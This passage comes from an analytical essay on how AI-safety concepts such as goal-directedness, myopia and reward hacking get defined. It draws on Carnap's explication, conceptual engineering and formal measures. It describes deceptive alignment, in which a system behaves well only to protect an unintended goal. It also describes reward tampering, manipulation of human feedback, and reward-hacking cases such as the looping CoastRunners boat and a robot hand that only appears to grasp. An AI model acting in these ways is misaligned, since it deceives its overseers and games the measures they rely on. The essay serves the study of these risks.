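Since then researchers have produced several formal measures, which looks like bad news for the commenter. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Daniel Dennett's view that a system has goals to the extent that ascribing them helps to predict it. Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. They construct the most random behaviour that would get the cheese equally often, and ask how much better this predicts the mouse than a coin toss does. Using natural logarithms, the average score for predicting the mouse is

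0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50

and for the coin toss it is log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that wanders at random gets zero.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that performance says more about ability than about effort. They define goal-directedness as

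(actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

The two measures differ even for mice. If a mouse scores 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, random wandering that succeeds half the time averages 0, and an 80% success rate averages 0.6.

| Mouse | MacDermott and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the cheese 80% of the time, could always find it | 0.19 | 0.6 |
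| Finds it 80% of the time, cannot do better | 0.19 | 1 |
| Always finds it | 0.69 | 1 |
| Always avoids it, could always find it | 0.69 | −1 |

The last row is less strange than it looks, because a mouse that never gets the cheese is plainly responding to it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a minus sign. The score in the second row depends on how one describes the mouse. If its nose is right 80% of the time and it always follows its nose, adding the smell to the model raises the mouse's score from 0.19 to 0.69. They acknowledge that their measure is highly sensitive to the choice of variables. Any system that behaves predictably, such as the twitching robot, gets the top score with respect to its own actions. They therefore describe the result as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness.

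Neither measure covers all five tests. The first does well on explanation, and the second concerns how fully a system uses whatever abilities it has. Neither gives a higher score for distant goals as such. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect next week only through tomorrow, the system must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. In this respect the commenter's view holds up fairly well. The formal work has made individual traits precise, as one would hope with a cluster, but has not produced a single definition that replaces them.

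Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goals have no fixed signature inside a system and that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and they argue that no measurement can settle which without first assuming a list of possible goals. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The experiment is weaker evidence than the argument, because networks can do the same task with very different weights, and signs of a goal are hard to find in raw weights.

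A network's internal activity is more informative. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate small mazes written as text. From the model's internal activity, they could recover a rough map of its position and the goal's as the model represented them, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. Its behaviour had some of the traits on Shimi's list and lacked others. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, and when a locked door blocked its path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Psychologists count ignoring distractions as a mark of goal-directed behaviour,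 so by that measure the model is less goal-directed than its ability to generalise suggests.

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* gives such a system a profile instead of asking whether it passes a threshold. The profile has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A profile loses less information than a yes or no, but someone who has to decide which systems to restrict will eventually need a cut-off.

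### Whether agency has a common cause

If goal-directedness is a cluster, Boyd's question is whether anything makes its features occur together. The best evidence so far that something does comes from Everitt and colleagues, who gave eight language models, all from the spring of 2025 or earlier, four tasks with toy blocks. Most of the models did not use their full abilities. These models measured a block carefully when that was the whole task, but took fewer measurements when it was a step towards building a tower. One model's output stated that it should probably measure each block several times, but it went on measuring each block once. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, with a few exceptions, on two other tests, one of which was whether a model would rebuild a tower after it fell.

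A common cause would produce that pattern. But all the tests involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues would like hundreds of tasks across tens of domains. They also note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. Such training could be a common cause, though a rather uninteresting one, because it could lower a model's score on every task at once.

Researchers also disagree about how much goal-directedness to expect in principle. In *Agency is not a natural kind*, SJ Beard argued that "agency" is a convenient summary of many facts about how a system makes decisions, and that it works well enough between humans but may mislead people when they apply it to AI. One reply proposed that evolution and reinforcement learning should repeatedly produce agents because both reward systems for getting results. Beard accepted that some goal-directedness would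 emerge this way, but thought it might stay imperfect, since evolution often produces solutions that are merely good enough.

*We are confused about agency*, a post about research culture, compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles and a great variety of mechanisms, so there may be no single theory to find. One commenter compared this to physics before Einstein, when the anomalies in the existing theory were clues to a better one. Another pointed out that before Darwin, people could also have doubted that a single theory would explain the variety of life. The Darwin comparison seems to merit more weight than the Einstein one, because it shows that a concept can look like a loose list until someone finds the cause.

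One word may also cover several concepts. *Nature, Agency, and the Nature of Agency* discusses Elijah Millgram's view that "agent" is a family resemblance concept like "game", which would undermine arguments that start from what all agents must have in common. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which biologists attribute goals. Two of these are the old debate about why living things in general seem to be directed at ends and the debate about whether particular animals are capable of goal-directed behaviour. A plant growing towards the light matters to the first debate but is hardly a candidate in the second.

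### Which kind of concept is myopia?

Researchers could test these possibilities for myopia by training many systems in different ways and checking which traits occur together. Suppose half of the systems fail to look ahead and half don't try to influence their readers' reactions. If the two traits are unrelated, about a quarter of the systems will have both. If they have a common cause, the share will be closer to half, and changing the cause should change both traits. If myopia is a loose cluster, the accepted examples would overlap in various ways, but finding two of the traits in a new system would give no reason to expect a third. If myopia is several concepts, the examples should fall into groups with different properties. For example, one kind of myopia might prevent deception while another doesn't.

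Demski's explanation of partial agency suggests testing whether several of the examples arise because learners get their feedback in separate episodes. Such feedback would make a system short-sighted, and it would discourage a forecaster from making today's forecast worse to make tomorrow's question easier.

Training a system to ignore the future doesn't obviously account for causal decision theory. Suppose a system is trained repeatedly on Newcomb's problem, with the discount factor γ set to zero and a predictor that correctly predicts each actual choice 90% of the time. Taking one box then earns far more on average than taking both, all within the same episode, so training favours it. (If the predictor knows only the system's usual habits, occasionally taking both boxes earns more, and training can push the other way.) The same training that makes a system ignore the future can therefore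 teach it to choose as evidential decision theory recommends. The button problem also separates the two traits, since an agent can give the future no weight and still cooperate with its predecessor. Short-sightedness and causal decision theory are therefore probably different concepts, and the examples about learning remain the best candidates for a cluster with a common cause.

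## Explication and conceptual engineering

If short-sightedness and causal decision theory are different concepts, a definition of myopia has to cover both or drop one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap treated such choices as an ordinary part of making a vague idea usable. He called this process explication and described it most fully in a 1950 book on probability.

### Replacing a vague concept

An explication replaces a vague concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. The researcher first has to make the old concept as clear as possible with what Carnap called "informal explanations and examples" (quoted in De Benedetto 2023). Johann Heinrich Lambert recommended similar preparation in 1771, advising writers to list a term's examples, counterexamples and neighbouring terms, and to ask what people used it for (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Explication*). Triangulation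 by examples resembles this preparation, although Demski's list had few counterexamples and no stated use.

Carnap's best-known example is the word "fish". People once counted whales as fish, but biologists wanted a concept that would support general statements about a group of animals, so they replaced the everyday concept with one that Carnap called "piscis". Brun (2020), in *Conceptual re-engineering*, gives its definition roughly as a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate that has gills throughout its life. This excludes whales, which are warm-blooded and have lungs, even though people had been quite sure they were fish.

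Carnap also uses the example of warmth. "Warm" only sorts things into groups, while "warmer than" puts them in order. A temperature in degrees also measures how much warmer one thing is than another, so physicists can use it in equations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* sets out four criteria for judging an explicatum. It should be similar enough to the old concept to take over its intended uses, though Carnap allowed "considerable differences". It should be exact, with clear rules for applying it. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that researchers can state laws or prove theorems with it. If several candidates do equally well, the simplest is best. All four are matters of degree and can conflict, so Carnap thought an explication could be better or worse for a purpose, but not correct or incorrect.

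By these criteria, defining myopia as a discount factor γ of zero is about as exact and simple as a definition could be. It is not very similar to Demski's cluster, because the greedy algorithm is the only example there that it clearly captures. Lonely CDT is more complicated and further from the ordinary meaning of the word, but Shimi and Hubinger hoped it would be more fruitful because they designed it to prevent deception.

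An explication can also reveal that one word covers two concepts. The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out in 1945 that plausible assumptions about when evidence confirms a hypothesis, such as these two, would make every statement confirm every other. The first is that a hypothesis is confirmed when something it implies turns out to be true. The second is that evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms whatever the hypothesis implies. The hypothesis "it is raining and the Moon is made of cheese" implies that it is raining, so under the first assumption, rain confirms it. The hypothesis also implies that the Moon is made of cheese, so under the second, rain confirms that as well.

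Carnap solved the problem by separating two meanings of "confirm". P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards.

Absolute confirmation: P(H | E) > t, where t is a threshold such as 0.9

Incremental confirmation: P(H | E) > P(H)

Rain makes the combined hypothesis more probable, so it confirms the hypothesis incrementally. But the hypothesis is still very improbable, so rain does not confirm it absolutely, and only absolute confirmation automatically extends to everything a hypothesis implies. The paradox came from switching between these two meanings of "confirm". Examples might never have exposed this, because a successful experiment often confirms a theory in both senses. Carnap later admitted that he had confused the two in parts of his book's first edition.

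### Strawson's objection

Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that explication does not solve philosophical problems. If people are puzzled about a concept they use outside science, he argued, giving them an exact scientific concept is only a way "to change the subject". Someone who wonders what it means to know something will still wonder after a philosopher introduces a technical term with clear rules.

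Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language. If a problem disappears in a clearer language, he thought, it was never a real problem. The paradox about confirmation supports him. His reply is less convincing in general, because someone has to show in each case that the puzzle came from the wording.

W. V. Quine judged an explication by whether the new concept does what people needed the old one to do, which is a better test than whether it resembles the old one. His example is the ordered pair in mathematics. Mathematicians need (x, y) and (z, w) to be equal only when x = z and y = w, so they can define (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. The pair (1, 2) becomes {{1}, {1, 2}} and (2, 1) becomes {{2}, {1, 2}}, which are different sets. Nobody had thought of pairs as sets of this kind, but the definition does everything mathematicians wanted from pairs.

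Most concepts have less obvious functions. Huang (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering, Folk Commitments, and Reflective Equilibrium*, describes appealing to a concept's function as a prevailing answer to the charge that revising the concept changes the subject, and notes that function is itself a theoretical notion. People who disagree about a concept may also disagree about its function.

Strawson also argued that showing an explicatum is an improvement requires comparing it with the old concept. That seems to require an exact grasp of the old concept, and anyone who had one would not need an explication. But Carnap's method requires only that people make it "practically clear" what they mean, for instance by agreeing about ordinary cases. Not all of Demski's readers could do even that with myopia. A definition could have changed the subject for readers who had learned the word from Hubinger,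 but it could hardly have done so for the person who complained, who had no cases to compare it with.

### Adjusting cases and definitions to each other

Carnap described explication as a sequence in which researchers first clarify the old concept and then introduce the new one. Brun argues that they often have to return to the first step, because an attempted definition can show that they misunderstood the cases. He prefers an account by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which people make judgements about cases and propose principles to explain those judgements. When a judgement and a principle conflict, people can revise either one, and they continue until their judgements and principles agree. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium.

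Brun gives the example of a cup of tea. Suppose the tea will taste fine if someone adds sugar. By a rule of classical logic, the tea will then also taste fine if someone adds sugar and diesel oil. Most people would call that a bad inference. They could give up the rule, or keep it because it belongs to a simple and powerful system and change their minds about the inference. They could also deny that "if" in English means what it means in classical logic.

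Demski revised his ideas about myopia in a similar way. He was dissatisfied with the definition by weights partly because of one case, in which it let a forecaster choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. He also used the general idea to question a case, when he doubted whether an agent should be called partial for refusing to wirehead. However, he still included fitting the world to goals in the list he gave his reader the following summer.

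Agreement between a definition and judgements about cases is not enough, because it is too easy to reach. One could define myopia as "whatever is on Demski's list", which would fit every example and explain nothing. One could also pick any definition and change one's mind about every case it gets wrong. Brun (2022), in *Re-engineering contested concepts*, rules out both moves with two further requirements. The final theory needs virtues such as simplicity, broad application and explanatory power. It must also respect people's initial judgements, so there must be a good explanation for each one it gives up. For example, defining democracy as government in the people's best interest would change the subject, because it abandons the firm conviction that in a democracy the people take some part in political decisions.

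Two theorists with different aims can start from the same judgements and arrive at different concepts. Brun argues that they need not be talking past each other. If they agree, for example, that Sweden is a democracy and North Korea is not, they share a starting point, as Schwitzgebel and Frankish did on consciousness.

Brun also thinks that researchers have to adjust whole systems of concepts together. The definitions of myopia use words such as "agent", "episode" and "output", each of which has caused its own problems. *A hermeneutic net for agency* proposes simultaneously questioning all the concepts relevant to aligning advanced AI, because someone who questions them one at a time has to keep relying on others that are just as inadequate.

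### Asking what a concept is for

Explication is one kind of conceptual engineering, the practice of assessing concepts by how well they serve their purposes and changing them accordingly. In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, the philosopher David Chalmers compares it to building a bridge. People design a concept, put it into use, evaluate how well it works and repair it if necessary.

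Conceptual engineering has drawn a complaint like the one about myopia. In a LessWrong discussion headed *conceptual engineering*, a reader of an introduction to the field said they had been hoping for a brief definition. They understood that the writer might distrust definitions that give necessary and sufficient conditions, but saw no reason not to begin with a short definition and expand on it once readers had a basic idea of the subject.

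The philosopher Sally Haslanger asked what gender and race are and also what we want them to be. In her method, ameliorative inquiry, philosophers first work out which purposes a concept should serve and then redesign the concept to serve them. Her best-known proposal defines women, roughly, as people whom society subordinates because it takes them to have female bodies. On this definition, someone who is not subordinated in this way is not a woman. That would be a serious objection if Haslanger were describing how people use the word, but she wanted a concept that would help to identify and fight injustice.

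Triangulation gives no such reason to exclude an accepted case, because its examples are things people already call by the name. A purpose can justify dropping some of them, and that purpose can be scientific as well as political. Until 2006, Pluto was one of the nine accepted examples that anyone explaining the word "planet" would have listed. Astronomers were discovering similar objects and did not know whether to call them planets. The International Astronomical Union then decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit, which excluded Pluto.

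### What should count as AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply this approach to AI safety itself. They defend the "Safety Conception", on which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The field then includes work on biased algorithms and breaches of privacy as much as work on machines that might escape human control. It excludes research with other aims, such as research on who may legitimately hold power over AI or on justice for people AI has already harmed.

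Harding and Kirk-Giannini use Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and an operative concept, which determines how they apply the word. For myopia, the manifest concept on LessWrong's topic page is about time, while Demski's list suggests a broader operative one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but that two trends in the field conflict with it.

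One trend is to treat AI safety as wholly or mainly about catastrophes caused by future systems. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, begins with accidents, misuse and other harms, then says the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. The other trend is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in a system, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce the risk. That approach would leave out proposals to license powerful models and philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents tend to seek power.

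Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between these accounts by asking what a concept of AI safety should do. They say it should help reduce harm from AI and explain why the field's central research programmes belong together.

They argue that both rival accounts explain the field poorly. Much of its technical work, such as interpreting what happens inside a model, concerns present systems as much as future ones. Small and large harms can also have the same cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. The engineering account excludes theoretical questions that have long been central to the field. They also reject any broader account because it would include projects with no shared aim.

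Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare how well the accounts would reduce harm by imagining three research communities, each organised around one account. The community that follows the Safety Conception ranks every project by how much harm it is expected to prevent. The other two communities rule out some useful projects in advance and exclude the experts who work on them from policy discussions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation now. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that research on social and catastrophic harms should appear in the same venues.

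They consider the worry that this would draw attention away from catastrophes. They answer that work on catastrophes would no longer get priority automatically but would still get it if it prevented more harm, which they suspect it does not.

The argument about harm is close to circular. Its first community is defined as supporting whatever prevents the most harm, so it can hardly do worse at preventing harm than the community it is compared with. In practice, the argument depends on whether a broader definition would make real funders behave this way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that work on existing systems is much easier to assess. A broad field might therefore favour harms that can already be measured, even if others matter more. The comparison also leaves out researchers outside AI safety. If another field is already working on bias and privacy, those problems would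 still get attention under a narrower definition of AI safety.

Their definition, the Safety Conception, also has a weakness they find in one of its rivals. They object that, under the rival definition, two papers could report similar experiments but only one might count as AI safety, because its authors had framed it in terms of future systems. The Safety Conception depends on what a project is "aimed at", so it can also classify two identical experiments differently if one team wants to prevent harm and the other is only curious.

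Harding and Kirk-Giannini claim that nothing narrower than the Safety Conception could do better, but they compare it with only two rivals. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from a definition in safety science on which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment, though they argue that AI researchers have since broadened the word. That definition limits which harms count without requiring them to be catastrophic. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim would be stronger if they had also compared the Safety Conception with this definition.

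The resulting definition also depends largely on the choice of purposes. Someone who mainly wanted to prevent human extinction could reach the catastrophic account by the same method. People can argue about purposes more openly than about what a word really means, but stating a purpose does not make others share it.

### Deconfusion and vague beginnings

Purpose is central to Adam Shimi's account of deconfusion, which he described as dissolving confusion by reducing a topic to better-understood ideas, with an application in mind. The application could be a solution to alignment or simply curiosity. The aim is to find the version of an idea that helps with the application, rather than the idea's essence.

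Shimi saw the resemblance to conceptual engineering but did not think it was the right starting point. In his account, conceptual engineering comes close to only one of three kinds of tool, the "handles" that explain a confusing idea in clearer terms, as definitions do. A list of examples is a weak handle, but Shimi thought it could be enough for some applications. The other two kinds are a new language, which researchers may need when the basic terms for building definitions are missing, and a translation that connects the topic with a better-understood field.

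He also described a kind of confusion in which people unknowingly change what they mean by a concept from one point to the next. Carnap's trouble with "confirm" is an example. Shimi did not think the remedy always had to be a formal definition, and named deception and myopia among the valuable concepts that lacked one. Another participant replied that they understood deconfusion as making fuzzy ideas well-specified, and did not see why it required an application.

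Richard Ngo defined artificial general intelligence as, roughly, AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people do. He admitted that this definition was imprecise, but pointed out that important scientific concepts often start out vague, as energy did in seventeenth-century physics, fitness in early nineteenth-century biology and computation in early twentieth-century mathematics.

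These concepts are famous because they succeeded. Eighteenth-century chemists also had phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, and later chemists abandoned it. Suppose that scientists work with 100 vague concepts. A historian who studies only the ones that become exact and useful will find that they all began vague, whether there are 5 of them or 50. Ngo's examples therefore show that a concept that begins vague can still succeed, which is enough to answer someone who dismisses a concept for being vague. But they are little help in estimating how likely a particular vague concept is to succeed. That would require a list of concepts that somebody drew up before knowing how they would turn out.

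The concept of energy also became clearer partly because physicists separated it from momentum. In the seventeenth century, followers of Descartes measured the "force" of a moving body by its mass times its speed, while Leibniz used its mass times the square of its speed. Physicists eventually kept both quantities, and now call the first momentum and half of the second kinetic energy. Myopia may likewise turn out to be more than one concept.

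### What myopia was for

Hubinger's original purpose for myopia was to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only to protect an unintended goal. On Haslanger's approach, this purpose can help decide which of the five examples to keep.

Greedy algorithms remain among the examples, because a system that cares only about its immediate reward has no direct reason to deceive. It might still cooperate with its past and future selves, as in the button problem. Causal decision theory blocks this cooperation, but it doesn't prevent deception without a short horizon, since a far-sighted causal decision theorist will behave well now to gain more later. The goal of preventing deception is therefore a reason to combine the two traits in one concept, even though they probably have no common cause. Even both traits together may not be enough if the agent is unsure whether it is in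 training.

Fitting beliefs to the world is ruled out because a deceptive system needs accurate beliefs about its developers. Stop-gradients help only if the trained system also learns to ignore the route they block.

The example about goals has two possible meanings. If it means changing the world to suit one's goals, a deceptive system does that when it misleads its developers. But if it means ignoring how one's actions could change one's own goals, it removes the motive for deceptive alignment, because the system has no reason to behave well just to protect its goals. Similarly, *Corrigibility Transformation* has an agent choose as if it were going to reject every update.

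Researchers have also wanted myopia as a way to stop forecasters from steering the people who read their forecasts, and they would choose different examples for that purpose.

| Example | To prevent deceptive alignment | To prevent forecasts that steer people |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithms | Keep, with causal decision theory | Drop |
| Causal decision theory | Keep, with a short horizon | Drop |
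| Fitting the world to goals | Keep, if it means ignoring changes to the goal | Drop |
| Fitting beliefs to the world | Drop | Keep |
| Stop-gradients | Keep, if the trained system also ignores the route | Keep |

A greedy forecaster may still announce zero, and a causal decision theorist may still announce the bank run. Only stop-gradients could serve both purposes.

Shimi and Hubinger had already put a purpose ahead of the examples when they developed Lonely CDT as an account of myopia. When biologists redefined fish, they excluded whales but still included trout. Lonely CDT departs further from the original concept, because it no longer guarantees even the short-sightedness seen in the greedy algorithm, the trait that gave myopia its name. By Carnap's criterion of similarity, it may therefore need a different name.

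## Turning cases into a mathematical definition

Carnap's criteria are useful for judging a proposed definition. Alignment researchers have also advised one another on how to turn a set of cases into a formula, and on when not to try.

John Wentworth thinks that writers who aren't doing mathematics should usually drop their definitions and give a few examples instead. He applies this doubly to people who define terms for rigor but never calculate with them. Once someone is ready to do mathematics, they do need definitions. Wentworth says the intuitive arguments for a formula should then single it out, as a set of equations can single out a solution. He credits Adam Shimi with this analogy.

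One commenter agreed with most of Wentworth's advice about examples but thought readers often also need a rough definition, marked as approximate, to get started. They mentioned words from their own career, such as "nanotech" and "smart materials", which people use so inconsistently that a useful conversation has to begin with a definition. The reader who complained about myopia had asked for much the same thing. A rough definition does little harm, because nobody will try to prove theorems about it.

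Wentworth illustrates his standard with circular definitions. A landlord who says that a big dog is one that isn't small, and that a small dog is one that isn't big, has told the tenant nothing. But circularity is not what's wrong. The equations

x = 2y and y = x + 1

define x and y in terms of each other, and they have exactly one solution, x = −2 and y = −1. If the second equation were y = x/2, it would only repeat the first, and x could be any number. The landlord's definitions are redundant in the same way.

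### Correlation and mutual information

Wentworth shows why this matters with an invented story. Early in the twentieth century, engineers at Bell Telephone have to build a secure communication system for the military. The enemy can observe some of the data, and the engineers want that data to contain no information about the secret messages. They measure information with Karl Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is easy to calculate, and design the system so that the correlation is zero. A few years later, a colonel tells them that the enemy has been reading the messages.

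A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the message X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the enemy sees Y = X². Two variables have zero correlation if their covariance is zero, and here the covariance is

E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] = E[X³] − 0 × 2/3 = 0

Correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. Y is high when X is at either end of its range, so no sloping line fits. But an enemy who sees Y = 0 knows the message, and one who sees Y = 1 can narrow it to two. Seeing Y raises the enemy's chance of guessing correctly from one third to two thirds.

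In the story, Claude Shannon suggests using mutual information instead. This is the average number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, that a sender saves in communicating X if the receiver already knows Y. Over a long series of messages, three equally likely possibilities take log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits each. A receiver who knows Y needs no further bits one third of the time and one bit two thirds of the time, for an average of 0.667. The saving is

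1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits

The engineers used correlation as a proxy, a measurable stand-in that agrees with the intended concept in familiar cases. In much ordinary data, variables that carry information about each other are also correlated, so the proxy would have seemed reliable. But the enemy needs only one way to read the signal, and if information can leak without correlation, a determined search will tend to find the leak. A training algorithm that searches for high scores can likewise exploit a gap between the proxy and the intended concept, without any hostile intent. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

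The engineers could patch the proxy by also requiring zero correlation between X² and Y, which would catch this leak because the two are perfectly correlated. They could then add another requirement for every new leak. As a commenter pointed out, requiring zero correlation between all functions of X and all functions of Y is the same as requiring zero mutual information.

According to Wentworth, the engineers could have seen the problem before the enemy did, because their reasons for using squared correlation applied equally well to other measures. The reasons were that it is 0 for unrelated variables and 1 for identical ones. Both are also true of the squared correlation between eˣ and eʸ, which in the example is about 0.07 instead of 0. Shannon's argument about saved bits, by contrast, leads to only one formula.

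Someone asked why there should be only one right measure. Wentworth replied that there might be several, since an equation can describe a sphere instead of a point. But in that case, the measures that satisfy the arguments should be the same ones that fit the intuitive concept. A definition is ad hoc if someone picks it from many candidates without a reason to expect it is the one they had in mind.

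Mutual information can also mislead, by including information that no real reader could use. One commenter gave the example of a hash function, which scrambles a number in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose someone picks a large random number X, publishes the hashes of X and X + 1, and then deletes X. The two hashes share a lot of mutual information, since someone with unlimited computing power could recover X from one and calculate the other, but nobody with real computers could find the connection. The commenter concluded that mutual information errs in the opposite direction from correlation, which misses information that is there, and recommended keeping track of the direction in which a formula errs. For the engineers, an overestimate is safe but restrictive, because much practical encryption relies on calculations that are too hard to carry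 out, and a strict rule of zero mutual information would forbid it.

Another commenter had wanted to use mutual information to measure how good a category is. Learning whether a number from 1 to 10 is odd or even provides one bit, and so does learning whether it is above 5, but the second fact is more useful to someone estimating the number. Their best guess has an average squared error of 8.25 with neither fact, 8 with the first, and 2 with the second. Wentworth replied that the formula was fine, and that people care about rough size because it affects more of the world. The height of a wall determines whether a bookshelf will fit and whether the building shades the neighbour's yard, whereas hardly anything depends on whether the number of bricks is odd. The commenter's example still shows that a formula can be uniquely right for one purpose and wrong for another.

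### Falling for a formula

Wentworth wrote about ad hoc definitions after a discussion of one Shimi had proposed for goal-directedness. Shimi, who has a doctorate in theoretical computer science, later described two traps for people with that kind of background.

One mistake is to become attached to a formula. A researcher tired of muddy arguments may quickly write down a mathematical definition and start studying its properties. Their arguments are now precise, but they may never check carefully whether the formula captures the idea they set out to study. Shimi recommends continuing to look for cases where the formula fails, and returning often to the intuitions and applications that made the idea worth studying.

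The other trap is to borrow mathematicians' standards. Shimi discusses three of these:

- **Complexity:** most deconfusion needs only basic objects such as graphs and probability distributions, so advanced mathematics is no sign of progress. Shimi allows that there may be exceptions.
- **Elegance:** a formula that leaves out a crucial detail is a worse formalisation, however neat it is. Demski's definition of myopia by weights, for example, was compact but failed on self-fulfilling forecasts.
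- **Generality:** if an idea will only ever apply to ordinary space, there is no need to find the weakest assumptions under which it would hold in stranger ones.

Shimi gave the opposite advice to philosophers and most social scientists, who would benefit from playing with simple models because they already tend to distrust formulas. This seems right, since the correlation example above took only a few lines of arithmetic and exposed a mistake that would be hard to notice in words.

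### Builder and Breaker

Demski recommends a game for finding out which ideas need a formal definition. It comes from a research document about getting AI systems to report what they know, which explained its method as an imaginary dialogue. The Builder proposes a plan for making AI safe and argues that it would work. The Breaker looks for a gap in the argument or a counterexample, meaning a plausible situation where the plan fails. The Builder then changes the plan, argues that the counterexample is unlikely, or adds an explicit assumption that rules it out, and the Breaker tries again.

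Suppose the Builder proposes to teach a system good behaviour by rewarding it. The Breaker replies that a system that cared only about the reward could score just as well in training, so the rewards can't rule it out. The Builder suggests that people also give feedback on hypothetical situations, and mark the ones where the system tampers with its reward as bad. The Breaker answers that the system might manipulate the people giving this feedback. Demski emphasises that the Breaker is claiming only that the plan doesn't yet exclude these outcomes, not that they will happen.

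Demski sees the game as cooperative, because both players want a plan that survives. Early rounds are informal. When the Breaker can find only small technical objections, the plan is probably good enough to be worth stating more precisely. If words such as "agent" or "optimisation" keep causing problems, researchers should work on those concepts. Someone who chooses concepts this way knows what a definition has to do before writing one, and so is less likely to become attached to a formula that does something else.

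Alex Turner objected that the game encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part" of the possible solutions. Turner gave the example of training an agent to approach diamonds, starting from a network that has already learned to imitate people. The Breaker would say that the agent might come to care about its training process instead of diamonds. Turner thought it might well learn to care about diamonds first, and that experiments could help settle the question. A Builder who treated this counterexample as decisive would give up a simple and promising method too early.

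Demski replied that the Builder is free to make this argument, and that the players should return to abandoned plans if the alternatives look worse. If an assumption can be tested, the Builder may test it next. Demski admitted to a bias against evidence from such tests, because experiments on today's systems may not apply to much more capable ones. Turner agreed that the criticism applied to how people usually play the game, not to the ideal version.

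Using counterexamples to improve a definition carries the same danger. If any imaginable case counts as a counterexample, the definition can become so strict that almost nothing real satisfies it. Something similar happened with the first formal definition of reward hacking.

### Reward hacking as a collection of cases

Roughly, reward hacking happens when an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) introduced the problem with examples about a cleaning robot. A robot that earns reward when it sees no mess might close its eyes. One that earns reward for cleaning might make messes so that it can clean them up.

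In 2018 Victoria Krakovna gathered examples from several existing lists into one and invited readers to send more. Her post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, called specification gaming a "somewhat vague category" but said it was meant for behaviour that is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution.

The best-known case comes from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its score, assuming that it would have to finish the race to do well. As Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell in *AI Finds A Way*, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire and crashed into other boats, it scored 20% more than human players on average. In another case, people judged from a camera image whether a robot hand was holding an object. The robot learned to place its hand between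 the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

As a definition by example, this collection is much stronger than Demski's list for myopia. The cases are varied, hardly anyone disputes the central ones, and readers usually see the point at once. Cassidy Laidlaw opened a talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, with the boat example and said that "you kind of know it when you see it". But every case on such a list is a failure, so a list of any length cannot show whether a designer could choose a proxy that is safe to optimise.

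### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out to answer that question. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designers want, with a proxy reward, which the system optimises. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that it earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

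J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy and a true reward function are hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They are unhackable if no pair of policies allows this.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. The numbers are the rewards for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen.

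| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Ignoring the kitchen never reverses a preference |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy favours the attic over the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms really are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy favours the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, over the kitchen, worth 3 |

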